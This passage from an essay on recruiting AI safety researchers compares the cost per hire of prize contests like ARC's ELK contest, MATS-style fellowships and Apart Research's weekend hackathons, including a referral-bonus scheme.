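An organiser can include these benefits in the formula by subtracting their value from the total cost. If ARC would have paid $1,000 for each of 164 people to learn about its problem, the net cost of ELK falls from about $304,000 to $140,000. But the organiser should first consider what a reading group or a course would have taught the same people for the same money. A contest has an advantage if the prize attracts people who would never sign up for a course, but very little if most entrants already planned to study alignment.

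### Fellowships and weekend hackathons

MATS reports that 75% of its past fellows work in AI safety. No talent-search contest has a comparable figure. Suppose a fellowship spends $50,000 per fellow on a stipend, mentoring and office space, and places the same share. Each person placed would cost $67,000, or $133,000 if half of them would have found such jobs anyway. The higher figure falls between the $95,000 and $284,000 estimated for the contest, so cost alone isn't enough to choose between a contest and a fellowship.

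Another difference is that the fellowship's figure covers jobs anywhere in the field, while a contest's usually covers only jobs with the organiser. Fellows also produce research and get months of training, so the $50,000 pays for more than selection. An organisation that wanted more outsiders could reserve a few fellowship places for people who did well in a contest.

Weekend research hackathons are cheaper and shorter. In Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), due to take place online from 11 to 13 December, teams will look for ways to tell whether a human is steering an AI agent. They will compete for $8,000 in cash, and each team must submit a written report. Top teams will discuss jobs or fellowships with Apart and its co-organiser Abarian, an AI security lab. Apart is also recruiting a researcher on AI cyber threats, so the hackathon could serve as a work sample for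 that job.

Unusually, Apart pays anyone who refers a friend to the hackathon the same amount the friend wins. This would cost another $8,000 if every winner were referred, but Apart pays nothing for referrals that don't lead to a prize. The scheme gives people a reason to invite the most capable person they know rather than as many people as possible, but it may also keep the search within existing circles of friends.

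If such a weekend costs $30,000 including staff time, one extra hire from about every five events would match the contest's $142,000 per extra hire. Three days give a recruiter less evidence about each person than a four-week trial, and a team's report may not show who did what. Selected teams can continue into Apart's fellowship, which gives Apart a longer look at them. The hackathon's page doesn't list how many past participants got jobs this way. Apart already collects email addresses at sign-up, so it could ask participants a year later what they do now.
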